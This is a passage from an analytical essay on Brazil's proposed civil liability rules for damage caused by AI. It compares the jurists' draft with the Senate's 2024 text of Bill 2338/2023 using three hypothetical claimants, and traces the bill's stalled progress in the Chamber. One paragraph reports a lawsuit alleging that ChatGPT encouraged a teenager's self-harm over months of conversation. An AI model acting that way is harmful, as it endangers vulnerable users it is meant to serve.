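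The wording nevertheless favours the operator, since the paragraph ties each company's liability to its participation. Industry groups had made similar proposals. The technology association Brasscom wanted liability to reflect each agent's effective participation, and ABO2O, another business association, proposed dividing it by each operator's control over the risk. Joint liability can be harsh on small suppliers. If the damage came to R$ 30,000, a start-up responsible for 5% of it would owe R$ 1,500 under separate shares but might have to pay the full amount under joint liability.

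When a company becomes insolvent, someone else has to bear the loss, and the victim is usually the worst placed to do so. An operator can choose a solvent developer or demand a guarantee in the contract, while a job applicant has no say in whose software reads her diploma. The commission could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence that made the companies jointly liable and allowed them to recover from each other. It also didn't specify who has to prove the percentages.

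### The three claimants under the draft

The rejected job applicant gains the most. Screening candidates is on the high-risk list and the employer is an operator, so she recovers R$ 30,000 without having to prove carelessness, even if the employer had tested the system thoroughly. However, a court might use the phrase about participation to divide liability. If it assigned 70% to the developer and 30% to the employer, and the developer was insolvent, she might receive only R$ 9,000, although existing law would probably give her nothing.

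Forecasting stock is not on the list, so the box maker relies on presumed fault. Nobody can establish whether the food manufacturer took due care, so under the draft it owes the full R$ 30,000. It would owe nothing if it could prove that it had monitored the system properly and had someone check unusual forecasts. It could also try to show that the box maker was solely to blame for printing without a firm order.

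This is a considerable change for disputes between businesses. IAB Brasil, which represents digital advertising, had asked the commission to keep fault-based liability between companies (Senado Federal). The draft instead gives companies the same presumption as individuals, even if the companies are large, well advised and able to negotiate their own contracts. The case for helping such a company is weaker than for helping the applicant, but a small supplier may know just as little about its customer's software.

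The shopper with the burnt kitchen already recovers R$ 30,000 under the Consumer Defense Code, and article 29 preserves that claim. If the retailer proved that its service had no defect, the draft might still let her claim under article 27. The retailer would then have to prove that it had taken due care, but its evidence that the service had no defect would often show that too.

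## The Senate text of 2024 and the return to the existing codes

Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023, based largely on the commission's draft, in May 2023. Before the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, senators removed the two-level rule that imposed strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. Under the approved text, the Consumer Defense Code, the Civil Code and special laws govern liability instead, and an added article covers the burden of proof.

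### How the Senate changed the bill

A temporary Senate committee on AI, created on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request, examined the bill first. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, had asked the jurists how the law should identify who is responsible for an event that AI causes. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024) describes ten bills that the committee considered together, several of which differed on this question. Pacheco's bill still contained the commission's liability chapter, while Bill 21/2020 made fault the default. Bill 5,051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, treated AI systems as aids to human decisions and made whoever supervised the system liable. That rule would have given victims an obvious defendant, but a supervisor often has little control over how the software works. Senator Marcos Pontes proposed replacing Pacheco's entire bill with 22 articles that included their own liability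 rules.

The bill attracted nearly 200 amendments, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported on the day of the vote. The parties reached an agreement, and the committee approved the text by symbolic vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. The bill then went to the full Senate under urgent procedure. On the same day, the Senate declared Bill 21/2020 moot and archived it (Senado Federal), which ended the proposal for a general fault rule in that form.

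Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, interprets the new liability chapter as a choice to preserve the continuity of Brazilian law and avoid a separate regime for AI. The chapter is close to what she and the other three liability specialists recommended to the commission in 2022, and to what the banking federation Febraban wanted.

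### Articles 35 and 36

Article 35 keeps damage in consumer relationships under the Consumer Defense Code. Under Article 36, the Civil Code and special legislation continue to govern other cases in which "AI agents" operate or use a system. These agents are developers, distributors and those who apply the system, according to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, slides from the Câmara dos Deputados on the Senate text.

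Article 36 also requires courts to consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk when they decide which liability regime applies to a case, unless another law provides otherwise. They must also consider the nature of the agents involved, since some agents already have their own liability regime.

These factors are better read as mainly helping a judge decide whether an activity falls under the risk clause in article 927 of the Civil Code, because the article listing them begins by stating that liability "remains subject" to that code. A victim could still argue that they permit strict liability for any high-risk system. Even on the narrower reading, the factors could make a real difference, because courts have seldom applied the risk clause and a victim could now cite an official classification as evidence that the defendant's activity was risky.

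As under the draft, companies first classify their own systems and the authority can revise the classification, so changes to the high-risk list also affect compensation. For example, one amendment would have removed systems used in the administration of justice from the list if a human supervised them (Senado Federal).

It is less clear how autonomy should affect liability. A victim would argue that a highly autonomous system calls for strict liability because there may be no careless human decision for her to prove. A developer might argue that it should not be liable for behaviour it could not foresee. The commission's draft had expressly rejected the developer's argument by requiring full reparation regardless of how autonomous the system was.

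The last factor resolves the conflict over doctors that the commission had left unresolved. The Senate text refers back to the Consumer Defense Code's special rule for doctors, and article 39 preserves liability rules in other special laws. Article 38 keeps companies liable for damage they cause while testing AI in a regulatory sandbox, a trial environment that the authorities supervise.

### Article 37 and the judge's discretion

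Under article 37, the judge "shall reverse" the burden of proof if either the victim is at a disadvantage (*hipossuficiente*), as in the Consumer Defense Code, or the way the AI system works makes it excessively burdensome for her to prove the requirements of civil liability.

Judges decide case by case whether a victim meets one of the conditions in article 37, but they must reverse the burden of proof if the victim does. Existing rules are weaker. Under the data protection law, a judge "may" reverse the burden, and the general rule in the Code of Civil Procedure also leaves the decision to the judge. Mulholland calls article 37 a mere possibility of reversal, which understates its wording. She objects more convincingly that it does not define how much technical difficulty is enough. Victims who can afford an expert to explain why a system is opaque will find it easier to persuade a judge.

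Article 37 has one clear advantage over the draft, which probably reversed the burden of proof only for fault, whereas the "requirements of civil liability" also include the causal link. But under article 37 a victim again has to decide whether to sue before she knows if the judge will reverse the burden.

The article also makes no exception for a defendant who cannot obtain the evidence either. This matters in cases like one Mulholland describes, in which a professional announcer claimed that a shopkeepers' association had used his voice without permission in an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software. The first judge dismissed the claim because AI had generated the voice. On 31 October 2024 the São Paulo Court of Justice annulled that judgment, held that using a commercial AI tool does not remove the user's duty of care, and ordered an expert comparison of the voices.

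Mulholland points out that the announcer could hardly prove that his voice was in the training data. But the association may know no more about Microsoft's data than he does. Article 37 does not repeat the Code of Civil Procedure's protection for a party that could not possibly meet the burden of proof, and a court would have to decide whether that protection still applies.

### The three claimants under the Senate text

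The table assumes, as before, that each claimant has proved the damage and the causal link. It also assumes that the court applies fault-based liability in the cases of the job applicant and the box maker, and that the retailer has no defence under the Consumer Defense Code.

| Claimant | Judge does not reverse the burden | Judge reverses it, care not proved | Judge reverses it, care proved |
|---|---|---|---|
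| Job applicant | R$ 0 | R$ 30,000 | R$ 0 |
| Box maker | R$ 0 | R$ 30,000 | R$ 0 |
| Shopper | R$ 30,000 | R$ 30,000 | R$ 30,000 |

The job applicant should get the reversal of the burden of proof, because she is an individual suing a company that holds all the records and she has no practical way to examine its software. Since nobody can establish whether the employer took care, she recovers R$ 30,000, the same amount as under the commission's draft. Her position is weaker, though, because an employer with good records could defeat her claim. She would then need the risk clause, and article 36 gives her a good argument for applying it if the authorities classify hiring systems as high-risk, as the draft did.

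The box maker's case is the hardest to predict. It is a small firm but still a business, so a judge may doubt that it is at a disadvantage in the legal sense. The second condition concerns how the system works, but the firm's main problem is that its customer holds the records. An expert with access to a simple forecasting program might find it easy enough to examine. The box maker loses the most from the Senate's change because it could count on presumed fault under the draft.

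Very little changes for the shopper. The retailer is still strictly liable, and article 37 could help her if the retailer disputed that its advice caused the fire.

### Mulholland and Polla on whether the codes are enough

Mulholland calls the Senate text a significant retreat from the commission's draft. Her view has changed since 2022, when she told the commission that grading liability by risk was premature for Brazil. She now argues that the bill states the obvious by repeating that the existing codes apply, and that it leaves gaps on causation, damage involving several parties, and prevention.

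Polla (2025), in *Inteligência artificial e direito*, concludes that Brazilian civil law is already adequate if courts interpret it in light of the new technology, so no new liability regime is needed. He points out that the term AI covers very different things, and that an injury caused by a driverless vehicle probably cannot be treated like one caused by a voice assistant. This supports a flexible standard like article 36, although the commission's draft also distinguished between such systems, and more predictably.

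Mulholland proposes a presumption of causation. A victim would have to prove her damage and show that the defendant's activity created a risk of that kind of damage. The court would then accept a probable link between the activity and the damage. A job applicant, for instance, might show that the hiring system often misread diplomas from her university. Article 37 could achieve much the same by making the employer disprove the link, so the gap is smaller than Mulholland suggests. But Mulholland's presumption would specify how much a victim has to show before the burden shifts, which Article 37 does not.

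A rule on proof also cannot settle every dispute about causation. Mulholland discusses the case of a teenager who died by suicide, whose parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that, over months of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged their son to harm himself. Even if both sides agreed on every message, a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's replies can be the legal cause of a person's own act. Neither the Senate text nor the commission's draft resolves this question.

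She also objects that the codes were not designed for damage that emerges from the work of developers, model trainers, infrastructure providers and operators. She prefers the draft's rule that each party pays according to its participation. The Senate text may well be better for victims, because it brings back the Civil Code's joint liability. If the developer in the earlier example were insolvent and the employer were itself liable, the applicant could collect the full R$ 30,000 from the employer instead of perhaps only R$ 9,000.

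She argues that the draft encouraged prevention by giving companies a reason to assess risks and document decisions, since their liability depended on it. The Senate text breaks the automatic link between classification and liability, but it still requires impact assessments, documentation, testing and measures against bias for high-risk systems, and authorities can impose penalties. Article 37 also gives companies a reason to keep good records, because they may need them to prove they took care. Under the draft's strict liability for high-risk systems, such proof would not have been a defence. However, companies lose the draft's stronger incentive to prevent accidents that ordinary care would not avoid.

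Mulholland also suspects that the change serves economic interests opposed to stricter liability. That is possible, but the text alone cannot prove it, since independent scholars had also advised the Senate to rely on the codes.

Article 37 also poses a difficulty for Polla's position. If existing law were enough, the applicant would not need the article, but without it her claim depends on whether a judge chooses to help her. Polla could fairly reply that the article changes procedure but not the standards of liability. This suggests that the codes can work for many AI cases with a firm rule on proof. Mulholland's criticism remains strongest on predictability, because two judges could reach different results for the same hiring system.

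### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee of 33 full members plus one rotating seat (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). He chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the tax reform's rapporteur, to write its report, and Luísa Canziani was to chair it (Congresso em Foco). The committee was still holding seminars in November 2025, when it met in Fortaleza (Carneiro and Fernandes, *Informação Técnica*).

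On 9 June 2026, Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Those talks matter because any changes the deputies make must go back to the senators. By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). At the start of October, the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

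As of December 2026, the bill is still before the Chamber. Leitão's column of 23 November, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026), described it as stalled and blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. He expects them to delay the vote as long as they can and then leave difficult subjects, including risk classification, to later regulation. He does not mention liability, but without a risk classification, article 36 would lose one of its main factors.

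The Senate's articles are still the latest version of the liability rules that either house has approved. Articles 35 and 36 do not make developers and operators strictly and jointly liable, although Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reported that the bill does. The newspaper also relayed warnings from business associations that a small retailer could be liable for faults in a tool it had only hired. The retailer in the shopper's case is strictly liable under the Consumer Defense Code, and would remain so even if Congress dropped the bill.

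Since article 36 relies on the Civil Code, a reform of that code would also change the law for AI. Bill 4/2025, which Pacheco introduced in the Senate in January 2025, would rewrite much of the code. As introduced, the bill extends the risk clause to activities that create a special and differentiated risk, even if they are not essentially dangerous and involve no defect. It lists statistics, technical evidence and common experience among the criteria for judging that risk. The applicant could then use a hiring system's error rates to argue for strict liability, whether or not Bill 2338/2023 passes.

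Pinheiro has made no known public statement since 2023 on articles 35 to 37, the Chamber's work or Bill 4/2025. The Senate text does affect the question he asked at the April 2022 hearing about explaining individual decisions. The Chamber's slides list a right to an explanation among the rights of people affected by high-risk systems, whereas the commission's draft gave that right to anyone affected by an AI system. Under the Senate text, the box maker would probably have to sue without an explanation.
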